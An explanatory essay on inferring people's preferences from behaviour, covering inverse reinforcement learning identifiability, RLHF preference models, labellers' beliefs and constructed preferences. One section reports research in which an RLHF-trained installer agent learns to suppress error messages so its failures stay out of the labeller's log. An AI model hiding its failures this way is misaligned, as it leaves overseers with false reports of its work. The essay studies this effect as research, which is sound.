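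Suppose a woman comes to a junction every morning. The left turn leads to an apple shop and the right turn to a bakery. She turns left on 73 mornings out of 100. She may want apples, or she may like turning left, perhaps because turning right means crossing a busy road. An observer who sees her only at this junction cannot tell the two explanations apart, however long they watch.

Now suppose the two shops swap places. If she wants apples, she will start turning right on 73 mornings out of 100, but if she likes left turns, she will keep turning left and come home with bread.

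The Boltzmann model turns this into a pair of equations. Let t be how much more she likes turning left than turning right, and a how much more she likes the apple shop than the bakery. Then:

Before the swap: ln(P(left) / P(right)) = β(t + a)

After the swap: ln(P(left) / P(right)) = β(t − a)

With β at 1, turning left on 73 percent of mornings means that t + a is about 1. If she turns left on only 27 percent of mornings after the swap, t − a is about −1, so t is 0 and a is 1, which means she wants apples. If she still turns left on 73 percent, t is 1 and a is 0. If she turns left half the time, t and a are both 0.5, and she likes both.

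### What one environment leaves open

The two explanations are related by potential shaping, the main source of ambiguity within a single environment. Shaping starts by giving each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. It then changes the reward function R as follows:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of Φ over the possible next states) − Φ(s)

Any action that leads to a state with a high potential gets a bonus, but every action the person can take from that state carries a penalty that cancels the bonus. The person therefore has no reason to behave differently.

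Suppose the woman gets a reward of 1 for visiting the apple shop and nothing for turning left. If we give the shop a potential of 1 and ignore discounting because the walk is short, turning left now earns 1 and visiting the shop earns 1 − 1 = 0. Shaping has turned a preference for apples into a preference for left turns. After the swap, the same potential would put the bonus on turning right. The two explanations are therefore shaped versions of each other only in the original layout, which is why the swap can distinguish them.

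Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much one environment leaves open when a person is Boltzmann-rational and plans ahead. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so a complete record of behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The observer can choose any long-run value v(s) for every state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy π:

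R(s, a) = (1/β) × ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

In a town with 1,000 states and four actions, an observer that knew someone's policy perfectly would still have 1,000 numbers to guess.

Each reward function can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for every combination of state and action. Shaping can move the point in n directions without affecting behaviour. These moves form a subspace, and behaviour in a single environment identifies the reward function only up to a move within it. In the junction example, the two axes are t and a, and behaviour in the original layout puts the woman's reward function on the line t + a = 1. The swapped layout has different dynamics, which tilt the subspace and give a different line that crosses the first at a single point.

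### From many experiments to two environments

Amin and Singh also asked how few environments an observer would need to infer a person's preferences. They imagined an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter first offers choices between many pairs of places at once, and each round halves the list of candidates for the person's favourite place. The same procedure finds her least favourite. The experimenter then offers a gamble at every other place. At the bakery, for instance, she can stay put or take a road that leads to either her favourite place or her least favourite. The experimenter varies the odds, halving the remaining range each time, to find the point at which she is indifferent between staying and gambling. Those odds show how much she likes the bakery on a scale from her least favourite place to her favourite.

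With 100 places, finding the favourite takes about 7 environments, finding the least favourite takes another 7, and estimating the values of all the others to within a thousandth of the scale takes 10 more. Amin and Singh accept that no real experimenter has this much control. In a more realistic test, the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10 to the agent and five others were worth 1. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5.

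They assume that the person always acts optimally and that rewards depend only on places. The second assumption would settle the apple example without any swap, because it rules out a preference for left turns.

Cao and colleagues also allow rewards for actions, and prove that behaviour in two environments can identify the whole reward function up to a constant. This holds if the only change to the rewards that shaping can produce in both environments is adding a constant everywhere. Watching two people with the same reward function but different discount factors can also work. The reward for turning left comes immediately, while the reward for apples comes only after a walk, so an impatient apple lover would turn left less reliably than a patient one.

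Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated this condition in a form that an observer can easily check. The observer arranges the two sets of dynamics in a matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent constraints it contains. Two environments with n states identify the reward function up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The condition held in all 100 of their tests with randomly generated dynamics, and for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray.

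Some ambiguity remains however many environments we observe. We can't learn how much the woman likes sunshine, for example, because nothing she does affects the weather. That may not matter to an adviser who can't affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents in a grid where the wind blew them off course. After observing four agents, each facing a different pattern of wind, they still couldn't identify the reward function. But every reward function that fitted the four agents' behaviour also led to the best behaviour under other wind patterns.

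### How different the environments have to be

These two-environment results assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how badly inference can go without exact knowledge. An agent prefers one of two states. In the first environment its actions don't affect which state comes next, and in the second they affect it very slightly. The two environments pass the rank test, yet the exact opposite of the agent's reward function fits its behaviour perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the second. An assistant that used this reversed reward function in a third environment, where actions matter, would do very badly.

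Suppose the shops at the junction trade places on only one random morning in twenty. The woman knows this, but she can't see which shop is where until she arrives. The equation for this layout is ln(P(left) / P(right)) = β(t + 0.9a). A woman who wants apples now turns left on 71.1 percent of mornings, and one who likes left turns still does so on 73.1 percent. An observer with unlimited data could tell the two preferences apart, but it would take roughly 2,000 mornings before this gap was twice the typical sampling error. After a full swap, the gap is 46 percentage points and four mornings would be enough.

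Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle. They measure how far apart the subspaces of the two environments point, using what mathematicians call principal angles. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward is harmless in both environments. The next smallest, θ, determines their guarantee:

loss in any new environment ≤ fitting error / [c × sin²(θ/2)]

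The fitting error is how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under the inferred reward function, and c is a constant that depends on the person's noise and planning. At the junction, the two lines meet at 90 degrees after a full swap and at about 3 degrees in the one-in-twenty version. With these angles, the formula gives a guarantee about 700 times weaker for the one-in-twenty version.

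Two sufficiently different environments are enough in the sense that a reward function that fits both closely will transfer to any dynamics. The same geometry also guarantees that a reward function inferred from a single environment transfers to others with nearly the same dynamics.

In practice, the fit may have to be extremely close. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the allowance for c grows exponentially with how far ahead she plans and how reliably she chooses. These are worst-case bounds, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether they could be much tighter. Their simulations fit the general pattern. They observed agents in two grids, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and tested the inferred rewards in two others, one with a south wind and one with no wind and rearranged controls. The rewards transferred better when the winds were stronger, because stronger winds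 made the two original grids less alike.

### Choosing where to watch

An observer with access to many environments must choose which ones to use, because each demonstration takes someone's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a method for choosing. The observer has a fixed list of environments with known dynamics, and in each round it picks one and sees one or more demonstrations there. It aims to find a reward function that minimizes the worst loss across the list.

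The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, the observer goes through the environments in turn. It has too little data at this point to judge which ones are informative.
2. In the active phase, it estimates the information gain from each environment and always picks the one with the largest.

Information gain measures how much the observer would learn from an environment, given what they already know. At the junction, a hundred mornings in the original layout give a good estimate of t + a but no information about t − a. The observer would learn very little from another morning there, but a great deal from the first morning after the swap. The researchers prove that, once the warm-up has gathered enough data, the loss in an environment is at most its information gain multiplied by a measure of the observer's remaining uncertainty. The environment the observer has most to learn from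 is therefore the one where a mistake could lead to the greatest loss.

After the warm-up, the bound on the loss falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds roughly halves it. The number of environments on the list affects how long the warm-up takes, but not this rate. The bound for an unlisted environment has an extra term for any part of the reward function that matters there but that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce that term.

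The researchers tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. The observer had ten environments to choose from and saw 100 demonstrations. In some tests the ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and in others a few were much more unusual than the rest. Each score is the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

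| How the observer chose environments | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| By information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then by information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Where its current estimate should do worst (an earlier method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The same one throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the list of environments was evenly varied, using more than one made the biggest difference, and which ones were chosen hardly mattered. Choosing well mattered more when the list included some unusual environments.

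The largest reduction in demonstrations came from a test with 100 mazes. An observer that chose mazes by information gain from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100, which is the basis for the paper's figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations. However, the faster observer skipped the warm-up that the proof requires. The full two-phase method caught up with it only after about 60 demonstrations, and the researchers conclude that their warm-up is longer than it needs to be.

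The observer often chose mazes where walls blocked off every goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it values all the reachable squares equally.

### When the person doesn't know about the change

All the demonstrations in these tests came from simulated agents that followed the best Boltzmann policy for each environment, so the agents in effect knew the dynamics of every maze from the start.

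Suppose instead that the shops swap overnight and nobody tells the woman. She still wants apples, so she turns left on 73 percent of mornings, as before. The observer knows about the swap and assumes that she does too. It solves t + a = 1 and t − a = 1, and concludes that she likes left turns and doesn't care which shop she reaches. The observer was rightly unsure what she wanted before the swap, but the second environment has made it confident in a wrong answer. An assistant that relied on this answer would send her left in every town she visited.

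Partial knowledge causes a partial error. If she has heard a rumour and believes with probability q that the shops have swapped, her log odds of turning left are 1 − 2q. The observer then infers that t is 1 − q and that a, its estimate of how much she likes apples, is q, which is actually how strongly she believes the rumour.

She would discover this swap at the shop door, though people don't always adjust to a change even after they encounter it. Other changes give no early sign, so someone who saves under an old pension rule may not find out that it has changed until she retires.

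Rolland and colleagues mention the relevant condition in passing. They suggest that an observer could watch one person in a changing environment, instead of several people in different environments, provided that the person "adapts to these changes". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for some error by the people they observe, which adds a term to their bound.

An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly allows for mistakes, provided that a single reward function, close to the person's true one, explains her behaviour in every environment on the list. This could describe someone who is slightly wrong about the goal of a task, or who chooses more randomly than the observer assumes. The inferred reward function then does about as well as she does, apart from the usual error that shrinks with more data. More demonstrations can't remove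 the loss caused by her own mistakes.

This allowance doesn't cover the woman who hasn't heard about the swap. One reward function explains her behaviour in both layouts, but it rewards left turns and isn't close to her own. If a third town had the same layout as the swapped one and a sign at the junction, she would read the sign and turn right. No single reward function could then explain why she turns left in one town and right in another with identical dynamics, so the assumption would fail completely.

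The allowance is also very small. With the experiments' settings, the formula allows the two reward functions to differ by only about five millionths, where a reward function has a length of at most 1. The method might tolerate much larger mistakes in practice, but the experiments didn't test it with mistaken demonstrators.

The guarantee therefore applies to someone who is close to optimal under every set of dynamics, which for a real person usually means having already learned how each environment works. The observer learns most from environments that differ sharply from each other, but these are presumably also where a person's existing habits are most likely to mislead her.

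A better model of her beliefs would prevent the false conclusion, but the second environment would then add no information. If the observer knew that she hadn't heard about the swap, both layouts would give it the same equation, t + a = 1, and it would stay unsure.

### When the observer doesn't know what the agent believes

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much can depend on beliefs. They study what an observer can predict about AI agents, not what it can infer about people's preferences. The observer sees how good each outcome is for the agent. It also knows that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment and always chooses what it expects to be best. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning its internal account of what causes what.

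In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It knows that treatment 1 helps 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 helps 40 percent, and it sees how each treatment's results vary with blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who are taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the original data. In one, treatment 1 would help 80 percent of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 would help 40 percent and treatment 0 would help 80 percent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

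Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible choices after a change, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. They derive an exact test for changes that fix a variable at a certain value, as the blood pressure drug does. Roughly, prediction is easier when that value was already common in the original data. The medical AI is not even weakly predictable, so the observer cannot rule out any of its possible choices after the change.

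The theorem doesn't cover people, who may be wrong about how things work even in familiar surroundings. But the example also implies that an observer who sees only an agent's choice can't always work out what the agent wants, because the choice depends on the agent's beliefs as well.

### Using general knowledge about people

Most people watching the woman at the junction would guess that she wants apples, even without seeing the shops swap. They know that people go to shops to buy things and rarely walk somewhere just to turn left. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to give a robot this kind of knowledge.

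The main example is a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot might learn a reward function that only covers packing paintbrushes, which would not help when the next class needs modelling clay. GIFT first prompts the language model with descriptions of what the person did and of other things the robot could have done, to get the intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets a new object, GIFT uses the language model to check whether the object plays the same role under that intent. If it does, the robot treats the clay as if it were a paintbrush and applies its old reward function without retraining.

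The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often each method correctly picked which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20 percent in the two harder tasks and 7 percent in the two easier ones. Methods that compared objects by appearance or name made predictable mistakes, such as treating a toothbrush as a paintbrush. A language model that matched objects without first inferring an intent also did worse than GIFT. In these simulations, however, the researchers chose the intents themselves and generated the preferred movements to fit them.

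The approach depends on the language model describing the intent at the right level of generality. One demonstration with a paintbrush fits both an intent to pack art supplies and an intent to pack painting supplies, but clay belongs in the bag only under the first. Amin and colleagues report that the level of generality can vary unpredictably, and GIFT has no way to abstain when its inference is uncertain.

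GIFT also deals with new objects, not with people who misunderstand their surroundings. A language model might well guess that a woman who keeps walking into a bakery with an empty apple basket doesn't know about the swap. But Amin and colleagues ask the model only what the demonstrator wanted, not what she believed.

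## The view that better evidence matters more than a better model of the person

A better model of the woman's beliefs would stop an observer from concluding that she loves left turns, but so would telling her that the shops have swapped. Some researchers prefer to change the evidence like this, by training people, rewording questions or collecting other kinds of feedback, so that the answers need less correction.

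Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots and other AI systems. A person, called a labeller, picks the better of two examples of an agent's behaviour. An algorithm infers a reward function from many such comparisons, and the agent learns to maximise it. The algorithm still needs a model of how people make these comparisons.

### Judging results or judging decisions

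The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip of behaviour with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret instead. Both models use the Boltzmann formula, with a score for each clip in place of a value for each route. In the usual model, the score is the clip's total reward. In the regret-based model, it is the negative of the total regret of the clip's actions, including any losses that would come after the clip ends.

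Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, so the reward-based model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash, while the regret-based model predicts that they will prefer the car that escapes.

The choice of model also changes what an observer infers. Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and a labeller prefers a clip of two steps towards the goal to a clip of two steps away from it. The regret-based model predicts this preference if the labeller wants the agent to reach the goal. Under the reward-based model, both clips lose 2 points, so the observer has to conclude that the squares nearer the goal are better in themselves.

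Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret-based model, unlimited comparisons reveal which policies are best for them. If people follow the reward-based model, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal this. For example, a gamble might offer an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. Someone who judges only by results, and never makes a random error, ranks winning above not playing and not playing above losing. She gives this ranking whether the prize is worth 9 points or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth 11.

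Another ambiguity remains even with random errors. In the reward-based model, adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, so the observer can't tell from them whether each step loses or gains 1 point. An agent that loses a point at each step hurries to the goal, while one that gains a point avoids the goal forever. Adding a constant is harmless only when the agent can't affect how long the task lasts.

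Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people who had learned the scoring of a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery, avoiding sheep and losing points with each move. The regret-based model predicted people's choices better, with an error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward-based model and 0.69 for guessing. With few comparisons, it also led to near-optimal driving more often. However, the regret-based model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in a field they don't know well.

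### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model instead of looking for a model that fits people. They used the same van game and tried several interventions:

- They displayed each clip's total reward or regret beside it. This was a proof of concept, since a real observer wouldn't know the reward function.
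- They trained people to work out one of these quantities and practise using it. They then asked about it directly, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far.
- They gave people the same training and tested them on a different game, with a spaceship and new scoring.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".
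- They changed the question in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places. Here they also tried to promote a prospects-based model, which scores a clip by its total reward plus any improvement in the van's prospects. Without chance events, this is equivalent to the regret-based model.

The percentages below show how often people chose the clip that the target model ranks higher.

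| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention, control) | Match in control group | Match after intervention | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Reward | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers displayed | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Reward | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
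| Training, new game | Reward | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Reward | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Prospects | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

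Showing people the numbers and training them in the same game both had clear effects. Rewording the question had much less effect, and only the question about immediate outcomes shifted people significantly towards the model it was meant to promote. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to promote the prospects-based model significantly shifted people towards the regret-based one.

People trained on the reward-based model followed it much more closely than the control group did, but their answers led to worse inferred rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguities in the reward-based model. Getting people to follow a model doesn't help if their answers then leave out information the observer needs.

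Regret training had no effect on people's choices in the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that people who received it were tired. They rated their difficulty focusing at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned the reward-based model. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already matched the regret-based model 73 percent of the time.

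The groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the reward-based group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret-based group. The people who remained in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

### What labellers expect of the agent

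The regret-based model assumes that labellers judge each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, point out that judging this way can be dangerous. Suppose a labeller compares a short road along a cliff edge with a longer road inland. If the labeller chooses the cliff road because it is better for a perfect driver, but the trained car still makes mistakes, the car may go over the edge.

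They replace the perfect agent in the model with the agent that the labeller expects. The ideal expectation is whichever one would lead to the best trained agent. If the labeller's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal estimate by at most δ, then:

loss from the mistaken expectation ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 1 point could lead to a loss of up to 100 points. The proof assumes that labellers compare single actions without random errors and that the agent learns their preferences exactly.

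Dandekar and colleagues also simulated agents that sometimes moved at random near a cliff, and labellers who expected different amounts of randomness. Labellers who expected the correct amount produced the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. But when the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time, labellers who expected perfection produced better results than those who expected the correct amount (3.11 points against 1.47). At 30 percent, expecting the correct amount was only slightly better than expecting perfection (−3.70 against −4.07).

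In one study, a group of people watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally but went faster in one than in the other. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving, although the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study shows that expectations affect comparisons, but the researchers didn't train a car on these answers, so they didn't test whether correcting expectations produces a better driver.

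They recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour during training. This would correct labellers' false beliefs before they give a judgement, whereas Reddy and colleagues' observer had to infer the false beliefs of Lunar Lander players.

### What labellers can't see

Labellers may also see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, imagine an agent that installs software while the labeller sees only a log of messages. The agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a program that requires the driver. The ordinary command logs either a success or an error, but the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed attempt doesn't appear in the log.

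Suppose a visible failure is 5 points worse for the user than stopping after the driver, and a hidden failure is 10 points worse than stopping because nobody knows to fix it. If a log ends with the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have failed and hidden the error. A labeller who thinks a hidden failure is 40 percent likely will judge this log to be 4 points worse than stopping. That is still better than a visible failure, so the agent learns to hide its errors.

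If the labeller thinks the chance is 60 percent, the same log looks 6 points worse than stopping, and the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. But the labeller's suspicion causes a different problem when the installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop. Stopping then looks 6 points worse than it is, while even a certain visible failure looks only 5 points worse. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway, because doing nothing looks suspicious.

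Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways in which this kind of training can go wrong, given unlimited comparisons and a log that depends only on what happened. The reason is that:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Training selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is truly worse than the best one, it must lead people to overestimate it more than they do the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The researchers call the first effect deceptive inflation, and they use "overjustification" for when an agent gives up true value to avoid being underestimated. Neither requires an intention to deceive.

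An observer could instead model what the labeller believes. Lang and colleagues show that this solves the problem in a similar example, and that a slightly wrong model of those beliefs then causes only a small error. Modelling beliefs doesn't solve the CUDA problem, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. Suppose the labeller thinks the agent was discarding errors in 20 percent of successful installations. Making the installations with discarded errors worth 8 points more and the other successful ones 2 points less would leave every comparison unchanged. The observer could therefore conclude that discarding errors is valuable, however many comparisons it saw. A log that also listed the agent's commands would remove this ambiguity.

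### Combining several kinds of feedback

Different kinds of feedback reveal different things. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) built an observer that learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops (when a supervisor interrupts the agent). Each kind has its own formula for the probability of the feedback under a given reward function. The probability of a stop, for example, rises as the agent's regret builds up. The observer combines these probabilities, so nobody has to decide how many ratings a demonstration is worth. How much each kind of feedback counts still depends on the error rate assumed for it.

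Using all four kinds of evidence gave the best or nearly the best result in four of six simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and all four kinds together scored 93.5, on a scale where 100 is the score of an agent trained on the true rewards.

Baur and colleagues then made the feedback less reliable than the observer assumed. When the observer had all four kinds of feedback, corrupting the comparisons, ratings or stops reduced its score by at most 10 percent. Observers that relied on a single corrupted kind sometimes kept only a tenth of their original score. But corrupting the demonstrations reduced the score with all four kinds to between 38 and 50 percent of its original level, about as much as corrupting all the feedback, even though each of these tasks had only one demonstration.

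The corruption was mostly extra noise in simulated feedback, but real people's errors may have a common cause that affects every kind of feedback. If the woman at the junction doesn't know that the shops have swapped, she will demonstrate the wrong turn, prefer it in comparisons, rate it highly and stop anyone who goes the other way. Combining all four kinds of feedback would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

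In recommender systems, one clear signal can be stronger evidence than many ambiguous ones. Suppose a film service plays the next episode automatically. Viewers who like a series let it play 90 percent of the time, and those who don't like it still let it play 80 percent of the time. For each episode, 0.1 percent of viewers who like the series and 5 percent of those who don't press a button marked "not interested". One press multiplies the odds that a viewer dislikes the series by 50, and she would have to let 34 episodes play to outweigh it. If she slept through those episodes, they would reveal very little about whether she likes the series.

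Most viewers never press the button, though, so it provides no direct evidence about most of what they watch. The designer also has to assume that a press means dislike, when a viewer may only want to hide a series from her children. This is a normative assumption, like Armstrong's about expressions of regret, but perhaps a safer one than assuming that people want whatever they watch.

### Asking about what is missing

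An observer can also choose its questions to fill gaps in what a person has already shown. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee. She carefully keeps the cup away from a laptop but gives little attention to how close the robot gets to a person. Standard methods would infer that she doesn't mind the robot coming close, then use their first few questions to correct that mistake.

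Merker and colleagues' robot sorts task features into those its teacher taught well, neglected ones and irrelevant ones. It keeps what it inferred about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then asks her to compare the two movements that should be most informative, which usually differ in a neglected feature. It can also tell her which feature to focus on.

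In simulations without these explanations, the new starting point improved the robot's results by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred rewards, and combining them worked better still. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers had told participants what the robot should optimize for and given the robot a correct list of neglected features.

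Focusing people's attention can also hold back the robot's learning. When the simulated person had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions continued. Her answers showed her preference for the robot's distance from people, but not how to balance that against its distance from the laptop. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features herself. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

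### Whether instructions change the preferences

A common objection to these methods is that instructing people may change the preferences the observer is trying to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the people they had trained how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.3 for the regret-based rule and 4.2 for the reward-based one, so people trained on the reward-based rule were often giving answers they didn't fully agree with.

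The researchers reply that they aim to change how people turn their preferences into answers, not the preferences themselves. They also considered whether training had simply taught people the game's scoring. If so, both models should have best fitted the same group's answers, but in the main experiments each model best fitted the group trained or prompted to follow it.

This evidence doesn't show that the training would leave people's own preferences unchanged, because the researchers had told everyone what each outcome was worth. Whether it would is hard to check outside a game. If someone's answers change after training, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the answers alone can't show whether their preferences changed or only how they expressed them.

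Another reply is that uninstructed answers aren't a pure record of preferences either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. They argue that labellers' judgements are more like survey responses than direct observations of stable preferences, so the wording always matters. Even when asked "Which path do you prefer?", people have to decide whether to judge the result or the decision.

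The objection seems weaker when the instruction is a fact than when it is a rule for judging. Telling a labeller that a car often misjudges bends lets her apply her own preferences to the car as it is, whereas telling her to consider only the score so far replaces part of her judgement. But badly chosen facts can also mislead. A video of a crash may make people more cautious even if the car rarely crashes.

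## The view that there may be no fixed preferences to find

People's answers often depend on how a researcher words the question. The wording may distort a preference they already have, in which case better evidence or a better model of the person could recover it. Or they may have had no exact preference until someone asked, and formed one on the spot. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. Where preferences are constructed, it is a mistake to look for a reward function behind a person's errors, because there was no exact preference for the errors to distort.

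### Prices from a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) offers striking evidence from six experiments. In the first, 55 business students looked at six products, such as a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates, with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer would count, so their answers could lead to a real purchase.

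Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Although these price levels were arbitrary, the students' prices were sensible relative to each other, since more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better of two wines above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If her number ends in 25, she is asked whether she would pay $25, which falls inside both ranges, so she could answer either way. Once she has said yes to the ordinary wine at $25, she has to value both wines at $25 or more, and the better one more highly. Her later answers are consistent because she remembers the first.

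Other experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could sample first. At MIT, 132 people heard a 30-second high-pitched scream. One group was then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another was asked about 50 cents, and a third wasn't asked about a price. Over nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 and the third group for 44. All three groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between the groups didn't close with experience.

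An observer that saw only those nine rounds could easily infer a stable dislike of noise with an exact price. Testing whether the choices were consistent wouldn't reveal the problem. Watching the same person price more durations wouldn't reveal it either, because the later prices would build on the same arbitrary starting point.

The effect persisted across several changes to the design. When the noises lasted up to ten minutes, students who priced the longest one first asked for $5.16, while those who priced it after two shorter ones asked for $7.15. When groups bid against each other for the chance to be paid, bids converged within each group but not between groups that had started from different numbers. In another experiment, people saw three anchors in turn, either rising from 10 to 90 cents or falling from 90 to 10. The first anchor influenced the final price more than the last. If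 people had treated the anchors as information about the noises, the order shouldn't have mattered.

The anchor had no detectable effect on where students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. But in the last experiment it changed how people traded one unpleasant experience against another, with no money involved. This counts against the harmless explanation that anchors only change how people use the money scale. The experiment offered 59 people a choice between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

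The groups were small and mostly students, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere. But people may also be uncertain about more than prices. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no pre-existing sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### Judging welfare from choices alone

Economists face the same difficulty when they use people's choices to judge whether a policy makes those people better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to make this judgment without assuming a hidden utility function. In their view, choices can guide a planner because they are the person's own, whether or not they reflect underlying preferences.

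They separate the things a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that affect the choice but that a planner should disregard. Exposure to an anchor is one example. They then replace the usual idea of preference with a stricter one:

x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available

Suppose a man would pay at most $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and at most $56 after seeing a high one, with every other anchor giving a limit in between. He would always choose the keyboard over $10 and $70 over the keyboard. Whether he would choose it over $30 depends on the anchor, so Bernheim and Rangel leave that pair unranked. They show that their relation never forms a cycle, and that no rule can rank more pairs without sometimes contradicting a choice.

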